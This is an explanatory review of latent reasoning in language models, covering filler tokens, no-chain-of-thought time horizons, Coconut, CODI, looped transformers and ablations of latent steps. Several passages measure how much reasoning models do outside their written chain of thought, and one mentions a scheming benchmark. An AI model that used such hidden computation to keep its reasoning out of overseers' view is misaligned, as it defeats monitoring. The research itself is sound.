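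Astra's answers may not come from one ordinary pass, because it reportedly runs some of its layers more than once before each token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that it runs them three or four times. The multi-hop post suggests why this could help with remembered facts. A model may store a fact in its early layers but not work out that it needs the fact until a later layer, after the early ones have run. Running the layers again gives it another chance to retrieve the fact. This is a hypothesis about a design that OpenAI has not described in detail. The comparison with Sol doesn't test it, because the two models may differ in many other ways.

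### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens such as dots add positions but no depth, so researchers use them to separate the effect of extra positions from that of extra sequential steps. If fillers raise accuracy because the model uses the added positions to compute, the original pass had too few positions for parallel work.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, cite tests in which two early commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, scored the same with filler tokens as without. To find out whether transformers could use fillers at all, they trained a four-layer model on two algorithmic tasks. In the first, 3SUM, the model must decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. Filler dots help because each dot can handle a different pair of numbers. At each dot, one layer adds the pair and the next checks whether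 a third number cancels the sum. The answer position then checks whether any dot found a match.

With dots as filler, the model reached 100% accuracy on 3SUM, while models that had to answer immediately failed on the harder versions even after five times as many training steps. In the second task, the model had to count the pairs of numbers in a list that add up to zero, but a code at the end of the list changed the meaning of every digit. The filler was the list itself, repeated after the code so that the model could decode each number on its second appearance, and accuracy reached 94%.

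To learn this, both models needed training data that mixed filler examples with written chains spelling out the parallel work, such as the sum of each pair in 3SUM. Ordinary step-by-step chains, where later steps depend on earlier ones, were not enough. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought current language models were unlikely to benefit from fillers, but left open whether larger ones might.

Larger models can benefit from filler text before the answer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in December 2025 that the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included a count from 1 to 300 before the answer. As far as is known, nobody had trained the model specifically for this. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as numbers. Repeating the problem several times also worked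 about as well, and it helped weaker models more reliably. Repetition has an advantage over dots because each position can attend only backwards, so the model can use the problem's ending when it processes the opening words in a second copy, but not in the first.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, July 2026) found that fillers also helped two open-weight models. On small systems of equations, fillers raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% when it had to recall a fact and add a number to it (e.g. Mozart's age at death plus 93), but only from 21% to 24% when it had to recall two facts and add them. Fillers placed before the question had no effect.

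Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with ten worked examples in the prompt. The figures below show accuracy for five of them, first without filler and then with counting from 1 to 100 as filler. The arithmetic problems contain five to seven nested operations.

| Model | Arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
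| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |

The disagreement is partly due to differences in how much a model can gain. GPT-5.5 already scored near 100%, so it had little room to improve. None of the seven open-weight models gained more than 1.5 points on arithmetic, where they scored between 11% and 35% without fillers. Extra positions don't enable a model to do a calculation that it hasn't learned or that takes more layers than it has. But a model with a low starting score can still gain, as DeepSeek V3 did on the systems of equations, so the gain also depends on the task.

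The choice of filler matters too. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B. The kinds that most reduced its multiplication score when the prompt contained no examples gave the best results with five or ten examples. Every kind helped on a task of counting variables in code. With Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or colours cut multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. A null result with one filler and one prompt is therefore weak evidence about other combinations.

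Averaging across tasks can hide these differences, because gains on some tasks can cancel out losses on others. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, another post from September 2026 (CoT stands for chain of thought), includes filler tests on nine benchmarks. Astra gained 12.4 points on Greenblatt's kind of competition mathematics with 500 counting tokens, but lost 14.2 points on a numerical test of strategic scheming with ten. Its scores didn't change on three benchmarks that it had already almost solved.

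### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues also converted the two open-weight models' hidden states at the filler positions into the tokens those states most resembled, which often revealed intermediate values. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts, the first appeared at early fillers and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were usually still there but the sum was missing.

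To check whether the answer depended on the filler positions, they copied the stored vectors at those positions from one problem into the run for another, which added the same number to a different fact. The swap raised the first problem's answer from 96th to 11th among the possible next tokens, and the model output that answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions clearly influence the answer, but the model seldom relies on them enough for a swap to replace it.

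The fillers did not act like a written chain. When the model wrote out a chain for the systems of equations, each intermediate value appeared inside the model just before it was written down. When the model was given dots instead, the values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as when it answered at once, but spread over many positions. Brauer and colleagues compare this to an ordinary single pass with more room, which is what the theory predicts.

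Some of the benefit may not come from computing on the problem. In one test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the fillers from attending to any earlier text, and Qwen3-235B still improved at multiplication. The model can't have used those fillers to work on the numbers in the question. The fillers may instead have shifted the model's attention or changed the position of the answer in the sequence. Rewarding Qwen3-235B for correct answers after fillers gave it strong preferences for certain kinds of filler, but no lasting advantage from using them.

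Latent steps add positions too, so part of a latent model's gain over immediate answers could come from the same effects.

### How long a task models can do without writing

Researchers can count steps only on tasks built for that purpose. For ordinary problems, they use a time horizon. They fit a curve to the model's success rate against how long each task takes a person, and the time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

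Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics without written reasoning, and that the horizon of leading models was doubling about every nine months. The horizon is based on how long problems take humans, but Opus 4.5 itself estimated these times, with reasoning switched on, for a typical entrant in the AIME contest.

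By September 2026 the figure for the best models was probably several times higher, but also much less certain. The Astra post used 37 benchmarks, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. Because so few tasks were hard enough to make the model fail, the curve hardly fell, and a fit to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The post then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every task. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes (range: 8 minutes to an hour). Leaving out the benchmarks on which scores hardly varied gave 9 minutes. The post's own judgement is 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 (range: under a minute to about an hour).

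A commenter on the post objected to the imaginary failures because Astra might well solve half of the real tasks that take people two to four hours. On this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, and we can say only that it would probably be above 8 minutes. The estimate with the imaginary benchmarks also depends heavily on the required success rate, falling from 19 minutes at 50% to a minute and a half at 80%.

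Depth seems to affect the horizon strongly. The post on Astra's architecture cites experiments in which open-weight models with 1.3 times as many layers had twice the horizon, though it warns of several confounders. At that rate, doubling the number of layers would make the horizon about six times as long. Repeating layers probably lengthens the horizon less than adding new ones, but even a few repeats could matter.

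However, a time horizon can't be converted into a number of sequential steps, because a person may spend half an hour on work that a model can do in parallel or has partly memorised. Astra's horizon on individual benchmarks ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku, to 2.6 hours for a test of monitoring an AI agent's actions. Astra answered chained lookups of up to ten hops perfectly, but often failed the multi-hop questions about Einstein's birthplace and the Danube. According to the multi-hop post, a person who knows the facts should be able to answer those questions in under two minutes.

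## How latent reasoning methods feed hidden states forward

When a model learns to write out its reasoning, a worked solution supplies the correct next word at every position. Latent steps have no such targets, because nobody knows in advance which vectors would be good. Coconut and CODI therefore train latent steps indirectly, through their effect on later text, most of which comes from two datasets.

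### ProsQA and GSM8k-Aug

Hao and colleagues built ProsQA to require search. Each problem lists facts about made-up categories and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. One problem asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The worked solution has three steps: Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. But the prompt also states that Tom is a dumpus and that every terpus is a fompus and a lorpus, and none of these categories leads to lempus.

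The average problem has 23 nodes (people and categories), 36 links and a shortest path of 3.8 links. The longest solutions have six steps. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the test set has 500 problems, so one percentage point is five problems. As in the pointer puzzle, a 12-layer model could follow paths this short in a single pass.

GSM8k-Aug is an enlarged training set for the GSM8K benchmark. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, needed more than GSM8K's 7,000 or so training problems. They showed GPT-4 five problems at a time, collected 400,000 new ones in the same style, and discarded any whose steps did not lead to the stated answer. About 380,000 remained. Latent reasoning methods usually train on a version that reduces each solution to its equations. For example, a company has 600 employees, of whom 30% got a promotion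 and 10% a bonus, and the question is how many got neither:

600×30/100=180, 600×10/100=60, 180+60=240, 600−240=360

The first two equations don't depend on each other, so these four steps require only three sequential stages. The solutions are also short, averaging about 20 tokens. Researchers normally test models trained on GSM8k-Aug on the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's original test set.

### Coconut

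In Coconut, a marker after the question switches the model to latent mode, and the last layer's hidden state at the marker becomes the next input. The hidden state at that new position becomes the input after it, and so on:

hₜ = H(x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question with its marker, and H runs the whole model and returns the last layer's hidden state at the final position. A second marker switches the model back to text. Hao and colleagues tried using a classifier to end the latent steps, but a fixed number of steps worked about as well, so they used six.

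Training begins with ordinary written solutions. At stage k, Coconut replaces the first k written steps with K = k × c latent steps, where c is one for ProsQA and two for GSM8K. If the solution has steps r₁ to r_M and the answer is y, the loss at stage k is

Lₖ = −log P(rₖ₊₁, …, r_M, y | x, h₁, …, h_K)

The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to the remaining text. The question and the latent steps don't count towards it. *MIRAGE* (2026), which derives the same procedure formally, notes that stage 0 is standard training on written chains and that the last stage leaves only the answer to predict. For the question about Tom, the stages are:

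| Stage | What the model has before the text | Text that counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Question | Tom is a terpus. Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus. Tom is a lempus. |
| 1 | Question, h₁ | Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus. Tom is a lempus. |
| 2 | Question, h₁, h₂ | Every brimpus is a lempus. Tom is a lempus. |
| 3 | Question, h₁, h₂, h₃ | Tom is a lempus. |

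At stage 1, the model has to continue with "Every terpus", so it would help if h₁ represented terpus. Gradients from the text flow back through h₁ and can train it to do so. But the model can also find terpus by attending to the question, and the loss is the same either way. By stage 3, the loss no longer depends on whether the model can state any of the intermediate categories. Hao and colleagues stress that their objective trains a latent step to help predict what follows, not to compress the written step it replaces. They regard this as an advantage because the model might find better representations than human language provides.

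Using GPT-2, Hao and colleagues compared Coconut with other training methods and with partial versions of itself:

| Training | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Immediate answer | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Coconut, trained only on the last stage | 76.1% | 14.4% |
| Coconut's stages, pause tokens instead of latent steps | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Coconut's stages, nothing instead of the written steps | 95.5% | 21.6% |

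Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than written reasoning on ProsQA and used 14 tokens per problem instead of 49. On GSM8K, it scored 9 points lower than written reasoning but twice as high as the model that answered immediately.

The other rows suggest different explanations for the two gains. On ProsQA, staged training accounts for nearly all of the improvement, since it gave 95.5% without latent steps. Hao and colleagues conclude that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck there. On GSM8K, adding latent steps to the same staged training raised accuracy by 12.5 points. Latent steps also scored 10 points higher than pause tokens, which add positions but don't feed hidden states back. Accuracy rose as c increased from zero to two, then fell slightly at three, when the training loss became unstable.

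Without the stages, Coconut did no better on either dataset than a model trained to answer immediately, even though it kept the same latent steps. Its gains shrank with larger models. With one latent step per written step, Coconut scored 31.7% on GSM8K with Llama 3.2-3B, against 26.0% for immediate answers, and 43.6% with Llama 3-8B, against 42.2%. Hao and colleagues suggest that the larger models' extensive training on language made the switch to latent steps harder.

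### Several search paths in one vector

A written chain has to commit to one category at a time. Starting with "Tom is a dumpus" leads to a dead end, and the GPT-2 models trained on written chains often invented a link to get out of one. Hao and colleagues proposed that a latent step can avoid this by holding several candidates at once, so the model does something like a breadth-first search, which explores all the branches together.

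They supported this by making Coconut switch back to text early and recording the probability it gave each category as the next word. In one problem, Alex belonged to four categories. After one latent step, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to one of them, lempus. After two, it gave 0.87 to rorpus, which descends from another of the four. Across the test set, probabilities were also more spread out after the first latent step than after the second.

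This shows that lempus was not the model's only candidate, but it doesn't show that the vector held the alternatives. Any language model can spread probability over several next words, and the position that produces those probabilities can attend to the question as well as the latent steps. Aswal and colleagues later tested the interpretation against control models.

A latent vector can hold many candidates in principle. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, designed a two-layer transformer in which each latent step is a sum of embeddings:

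hₜ = (sum of the embeddings of all nodes within t links of the start) / √(number of those nodes)

In the question about Tom, h₁ would combine Tom, terpus and dumpus. The second step would add fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus, and the third would add yerpus and lempus, but no step would add scrompus.

The first layer copies the two ends of each link to a single position. In the second layer, the current latent step attends to every link that starts at a node in its sum and adds the node at the other end. A small network then removes noise and evens out the nodes' weights. To answer, the model picks whichever of the two candidates has the larger weight in the last latent step.

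This design needs as many latent steps as there are links on the longest of the shortest paths between nodes. The best method found so far for written steps in a transformer of fixed depth needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of nodes, but Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a shorter written chain could work. Their design also needs vectors whose width grows with the vocabulary.

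Zhu and colleagues then trained two-layer models from scratch on ProsQA problems with three or four hops. The model trained with Coconut had almost perfect accuracy, while models that wrote out their reasoning or answered immediately reached about 75%. A 12-layer model that wrote out its reasoning reached 83%. Coconut's latent vectors resembled the embeddings of reachable nodes more than those of unreachable ones, and the resemblance was strongest for nodes on the correct path.

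The pattern hardly changed when the training target at each stage was a random node at the right distance rather than the next node on the correct path. This is better evidence for parallel search than the word probabilities, because it comes from the vectors. It may not hold for GPT-2, which has six times as many layers and so could do more of the search in a single pass.

The solutions in the training data show only one path, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to keep several. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified two-layer model in *Emergence of Superposition* and found that training first strengthens the match between a latent step and the links leaving its nodes, then stops strengthening it. Because the match stays moderate, several candidates keep similar weights. If it kept growing, the model would put nearly all its weight on nodes with many incoming links.

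*Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that on ProsQA, nodes further from the start tend to gain support at later latent steps (correlation 0.83). This is consistent with a search that moves outwards one link at a time, but a correlation can't establish that each step builds on the one before.

### CODI

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, attributed Coconut's shortfall on GSM8K to its staged training, since a model can forget what it learned earlier as the training changes. CODI has no stages and runs the same model on each problem in two ways. In the teacher run, the model learns to write the solution and the answer. In the student run, it takes six latent steps and then gives the answer. During these steps, the model feeds hidden states back in as Coconut does, except that a small network transforms each one first.

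In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday and six times as far on Tuesday. His total from Monday to Wednesday is 41 miles, and the question is how far he walks on Wednesday. The full solution has three steps:

4×6=24, 4+24=28, 41−28=13

The teacher run contains the question, the first two equations and "The answer is: 13". Shen and colleagues leave out the last equation, because the model could otherwise copy 13 from it. The student run contains the question, six latent steps and the same final phrase. CODI then compares the two runs at the colon, just before the answer. If tₗ and sₗ are the teacher's and student's hidden states there after layer l, and the model has N layers, the alignment loss is

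L_align = (1/N) × Σₗ |tₗ − sₗ|

The gradient passes only through sₗ, so the student's states move towards the teacher's and not the other way round. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_align

L_teacher is the usual loss on the written solution and answer, and L_student is the loss on the answer after the latent steps. The teacher's state at the colon reflects the equations, since that position can attend to them. By matching that state, the student should get the benefit of the written steps without having to write them.

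With GPT-2, CODI was the first method of this kind to match written reasoning on GSM8K, scoring 43.7% against 44.1%. With Llama 3.2-1B, it scored 55.6% against 61.6%. GPT-2 and Llama models trained to answer immediately scored 19.1% and 30.9%, respectively. CODI answered about 2.7 times as fast as the models that wrote out equations. Without the alignment loss, GPT-2 scored 24.5%, even though it still learned to write solutions in the teacher run. Including the last equation lowered CODI's GPT-2 score from 43.7% to 31.7%, which supports the concern about copying.

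None of the three losses specifies what a latent step should contain. Shen and colleagues still found intermediate results when they converted the hidden states into the tokens they most resembled. In Walt's problem, 24 appeared first and 28 appeared three times afterwards, with punctuation in between. Among correctly answered problems with one intermediate result, that result was among the five closest tokens in 97.1% of cases. For problems with three, the figure was 75.0%. The latent steps therefore contain the values, which is the weakest of the four claims about their use.

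The alignment doesn't show whether the answer uses the latent steps, because the colon can also attend to the question, and the student could match the teacher's state by doing the arithmetic directly. The training signal for the first latent step also has to pass back through all the later ones, which Shen and colleagues note may make optimisation hard. Other methods, including *SIM-CoT* (2025) and CoLaR, give each latent step its own target.

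Short, tidy solutions may make all of these methods look more effective than they are. Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, also trained models on harder mathematics problems, using solutions of about 350 tokens that a language model had written. Performance dropped by roughly 60%, both for CODI and for their own method, which gives latent steps direct targets. CODI nearly matches written reasoning on grade-school problems with concise solutions, but that result may not extend to longer reasoning.

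### Removing the written steps without replacing them

Coconut's stages come from an earlier method called stepwise internalisation, which has no latent steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, start with a model that writes out its reasoning and delete the written tokens from the beginning of the solution, eight per pass through the training data in most experiments. If s tokens z₁ to zₛ have gone from a solution of m tokens, the loss is

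L = −log P(zₛ₊₁, …, z_m, y | x)

This is the same loss as Coconut's, except that nothing replaces the deleted text. By the end of training, the model goes straight from the question to the answer. The written steps have influenced its weights but are no longer in its input.

After stepwise internalisation, GPT-2 small multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time. When trained on answers alone, the same model was correct only 29% of the time on four-digit numbers. On GSM8K, stepwise internalisation raised GPT-2 small's accuracy from 13% to 30% and Mistral 7B's from 38% to 51%, though written reasoning was still more accurate, at 41% and 68%. Hao and colleagues report that the method reached 98.2% accuracy on ProsQA, slightly above Coconut.

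Deng and colleagues point out that GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, far fewer than the steps in a written nine-digit multiplication. The model must therefore do much of the work in parallel. It also gets some extra depth while answering, because it writes the product one digit at a time, lowest digit first, and each digit takes another pass through the layers.

Deleting tokens from the end of the solution worked much worse than deleting them from the beginning, perhaps because the model then has only the few positions near the answer in which to redo the lost work. When tokens at the beginning are deleted, it can spread the work across the positions of the question. Training was also fragile. In one comparison, two runs differed only in their random seed, yet one solved the task and the other failed.

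Coconut trains a model in much the same way as stepwise internalisation, by gradually removing the written steps. The model may learn to use its latent steps instead, or it may learn to do without any steps, as it does with stepwise internalisation.

### Looped models

Coconut and CODI send one vector to a new position, whereas a looped model sends the hidden states at every position back through the same layers. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the basic design as

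h₀ = P(x)

hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ), for r = 0, …, R − 1

y = G(h_R)

h stands for the hidden states at all positions. P produces the initial states from the prompt, F is the repeated block of layers, and G turns the final states into a prediction. If F has L layers, looping it R times applies RL layers in sequence but uses only L layers' worth of parameters.

Extra depth can help even without extra parameters. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add up to 32 three-digit numbers in one go. With 32 numbers, a one-layer model solved none of the problems, one looped 12 times solved 99.6%, and an ordinary 12-layer model solved all of them. They also proved that a looped model can reproduce T written steps in T loops. But Le and colleagues point out that the proof also gives the model extra positions, wider hidden states and more attention heads,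 so loops alone don't account for this result.

The same approach works for general language models. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, repeats a block of four layers up to 50 times, giving up to 200 layers in sequence plus those outside the block. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, reports that more loops dramatically improved the model's performance on reasoning tasks, although it had no specialised training data for reasoning.

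Huginn's training varies the number of loops and applies the loss only to the prediction after the last loop, so the states in between can take any form. Some other looped models also learn to predict the next token from intermediate loops, so that they can stop early.

Looping doesn't lengthen the sequence, which *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) stresses as an advantage over Coconut and pause tokens. But according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), every loop adds a full run through the repeated block, and a standard cache stores separate keys and values for each loop.

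### Access to the prompt

The four methods differ in how the model can produce an answer without using the latent steps. In the table, L is the number of layers in one pass (except in the last row), and K is the number of latent steps.

| Method | What training scores | Layers in sequence before the first answer token | The answer's access to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Remaining written steps and answer | (K + 1)L | Direct, by attention |
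| CODI | Answer, match at the colon, teacher's text | (K + 1)L | Direct, by attention |
| Stepwise internalisation | Remaining written tokens and answer | L | Direct, with no other route |
| Looped model | Usually the last loop's prediction | RL, plus layers outside the loop | Through the looped states |

In a looped model, the hidden state passes through every loop before the model produces an answer, so attention can't bypass a loop as it can a latent step. But the answer may already be complete after the second loop, with later loops only passing it along. Huginn also feeds the original input to the repeated block at every loop, so a late loop could work from the prompt without relying much on earlier ones.

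Throughout training, Coconut and CODI let the model predict the answer directly from the question. A model that did so correctly while ignoring its latent steps would have the same loss on the answer as a model that depended on them.

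## Removing, shortening and corrupting the latent steps

Training with Coconut or CODI doesn't guarantee that the finished model relies on its latent steps. Experimenters can test whether it does by making the model answer after only some of the steps, making it answer without any, or overwriting the latent vectors. Accuracy usually stays almost the same on logic puzzles and falls on arithmetic, though the fall isn't always caused by a loss of reasoning.

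### Ending the latent steps early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested twelve latent-reasoning models, one for each combination of two methods (Coconut and CODI), two base models (GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2-1B) and three datasets (GSM8k-Aug, ProsQA and PrOntoQA). In PrOntoQA, the model must decide whether a statement such as "Max is not wooden" is true, given a list of rules about made-up categories. Each problem takes six steps of deduction, with fewer dead ends than in ProsQA.

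The models normally take six latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the marker that ends latent reasoning after zero to five steps, and compared each answer with the one the model gave after all six. Suppose a model answers 12 with no latent steps, 15 after one, 18 after two, 15 after three, and 18 from the fourth step on. Its *first match* is at two steps, where it first gives its final answer. Its *stable match* is at four, because more steps no longer change the answer. Models that write out their reasoning took the same test, with whole written steps removed. The table shows the stable match as an average percentage of the model's steps:

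| Base model | Dataset | Written chain | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | GSM8k-Aug | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2 small | PrOntoQA | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-2 small | ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | GSM8k-Aug | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | PrOntoQA | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the two logic datasets, the latent models almost always gave their final answer before taking any latent steps, while the written-reasoning models needed 47% to 98% of their steps. The lower figures for written reasoning may understate the steps needed, because PrOntoQA questions have only two possible answers. A model that always answered "true" until its last step would match its final answer on about half the problems, so its average would be near 50%.

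On arithmetic, the GPT-2 Coconut model needed about four of its six latent steps on average, but the number varied widely between problems. The Llama Coconut model needed little more than one. It also gained little from its latent steps, scoring 35.7% on GSM8k-Aug, against 30.1% for a Llama model trained to answer immediately.

These figures measure how many steps the model takes before its answer matches its own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so they don't show how many steps it needs to be accurate. On GSM8k-Aug, the final answer of GPT-2 with Coconut is wrong about two times in three. If the model gives the same wrong answer after one step as after six, the problem counts as needing only one step.

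When models reason in writing, their answers also often settle early. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped the reasoning at that point in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, which shortened it by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. The latent models in the table are unusual because their answers to logic puzzles settle before the latent steps begin.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. For each problem, they recorded the first latent step after which the model could give the correct answer. On CommonsenseQA, the share of problems solved rose within the first few steps and then levelled off, while on GSM8K it often kept rising up to the sixth. But this measure counts a problem as solved even if the model gets it right after two steps and wrong after six. The share therefore cannot fall, and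 each extra step gives the model another chance to guess correctly, so the rise on GSM8K overstates how much the later steps improve accuracy.

An experimenter can also let the model write out the rest of its reasoning after a few latent steps. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, tried this with Coconut on GSM8K to see whether latent steps search several paths at once. The standard model often skipped the remaining steps and answered immediately, so they changed its training. They then sampled 100 continuations per problem and found, on average, 28 different final answers after one latent step and 9 after one written step.

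After five latent steps the number had fallen to 16. Cui and colleagues argue that a breadth-first search would have kept adding possibilities, so the model must be discarding some. But a successful search should also narrow to one answer eventually. The variety didn't help the model choose the right answer. Taking the most common of the 100 answers gave 39.4% accuracy after five latent steps, compared with 43.6% after five written ones.

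If a model fails when its latent steps are cut short or deleted altogether, the failure doesn't prove that it needed the missing steps. A model that fails when stopped after two of its six latent steps may have needed the other four, or it may never have learned to answer at that point.

### Running no latent steps

Without latent steps, the model must answer directly from the question. On every ProsQA problem, the GPT-2 Coconut model in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's test gave the same answer with zero latent steps as with six. This contradicts the view that the model needs its latent steps to search through the categories.

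PrOntoQA may not require a search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that you can solve every problem in it by starting from the person in the question and always moving to the category with the most categories and properties directly under it, until you reach the property in question. Such categories also appear more often in the prompt, so a model could find the path by counting mentions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe didn't establish that their models do this, but high accuracy on PrOntoQA is not good evidence of multi-step deduction.

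On ProsQA, the number of layers seems to matter. *The Illusion of Superposition?* trained Coconut models of different depths from scratch.

In *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), models with two or four layers scored much lower on ProsQA without their latent steps, in all three training runs. Deeper models lost less, and the loss varied more between runs. This is consistent with a 12-layer model having more depth than it needs for ProsQA's short paths, while a two-layer model has too little. Whether a model needs latent steps on a given dataset can therefore depend on its depth.

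Cui and colleagues also ran models with no latent steps and compared Coconut and CODI with two methods that give each latent step its own target. SIM-CoT trains each latent step so that a decoder can recover the matching written step from it. CoLaR averages the vectors for each group of a few tokens in a written solution (five in this test) and trains the latent steps to match the averages.

On ProsQA, removing the latent steps made almost no difference except with CoLaR, which fell to about 50%, the guessing rate. On GSM8K, Llama with CODI still scored around 30% without its latent steps, compared with 55.6% with them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Llama model also scored about 30% after training to answer immediately. So without latent steps, the CODI model does roughly as well as a model that never had them, and its other 25 points or so depend on having them. The model may, however, need only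 the extra positions and not what the vectors contain.

Without its latent steps, CoLaR's accuracy on GSM8K fell almost to zero. Cui and colleagues conclude that its stricter targets force the model to put useful information in those steps. But even with them, CoLaR scored only 25.2% on GSM8K with Llama, compared with 30.1% for the immediate-answer model. The figures come from different training set-ups, but they suggest that a model can depend heavily on its latent steps and still do no better than one that answers immediately.

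### Models trained to answer in three ways

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained another twelve models to answer immediately, after a written chain of reasoning or after latent steps, depending on a marker in the prompt. This let them compare latent steps with immediate answers that the model had practised. In each model, the three modes share weights and training data, so differences in accuracy are easier to attribute to the steps themselves.

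| Model | GSM8k-Aug: at once | Written | Latent | ProsQA: at once | Written | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 22.4% | 41.3% | 22.1% | 94.2% | 88.2% | 94.2% |
| Llama, Coconut | 29.2% | 59.4% | 30.1% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 27.8% | 37.2% | 33.7% | 79.8% | 72.6% | 80.0% |
| Llama, CODI | 36.1% | 53.6% | 33.7% | 96.8% | 94.8% | 96.4% |

Using latent steps instead of answering immediately changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points on ProsQA and 0.3 points on PrOntoQA. When GPT-2 answered without latent steps, it scored about 18 points higher on ProsQA after the Coconut version of this training than after training on answers alone, so most of Coconut's lead on ProsQA again comes from its training.

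The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. Latent steps raised GPT-2 with CODI's score by 5.9 points, made little difference to the Coconut models and lowered Llama with CODI's score by 2.4 points. But all four models scored lower in latent mode than models trained only for latent reasoning. Llama with CODI scored 33.7% instead of 56.0%, and GPT-2 with Coconut 22.1% instead of 33.1%. Training on immediate answers directly strengthens a model's ability to answer without latent steps, and it may have kept these models from learning to use those steps. Cywiński and colleagues, whose method Dilgren and Wiegreffe followed, had earlier found a gain of 4.9 points for Llama with CODI, so whether the effect is positive or negative isn't settled either.

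### What the arithmetic steps contain

Because the models trained only for latent reasoning needed some of their steps on GSM8k-Aug, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for the expected calculations in the latent steps. For each step, they listed the ten vocabulary tokens closest to its vector. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. For GPT-2 with Coconut, the top-ranked number was 30 at an early step, then 40, then the total, 70.

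A computer search checked whether such lists contained a complete solution, with every number appearing before the result that depends on it. When the search could also use numbers from the question, it found a valid solution for 93% of the problems that GPT-2 with Coconut answered correctly, and for 65% to 71% with the other three models. Without those numbers, the rate fell to 65% for GPT-2 with Coconut and to 8% to 17% for the others, which mostly stored results but not the numbers used to compute them.

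Solutions to unrelated problems appeared only 2% to 8% of the time, even when the researchers counted the best of five, so the lists don't match just any solution. Correct solutions also appeared in 24% to 36% of the problems the models got wrong. In one of these, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The latent steps contained 40 and, more faintly, the correct answer of 60. But 140 was stronger, and the model answered 140.

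Longer solutions were harder to find. For GPT-2 with Coconut, the share of solutions found fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones. The training may partly explain this, because it gives each written step two latent steps but stops at six, which is enough for only three written steps.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then tried to recover the model's calculations without knowing the solution in advance. They guessed which calculation produced each number in the latent steps, changed one of that calculation's inputs in the question, and checked whether the number changed accordingly. For GPT-2 with Coconut, they could confirm a full solution for 67% of correct answers when every calculation had to pass all three checks, and for 93% when each had to pass only one.

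The researchers conclude that the models probably solve arithmetic problems by calculating intermediate results and combining them. The checks make it likely that the numbers in the latent steps come from the expected calculations. But the checks don't show that the model uses those numbers to produce its answer, because changing the question also changes whatever the model computes on the direct route from question to answer.

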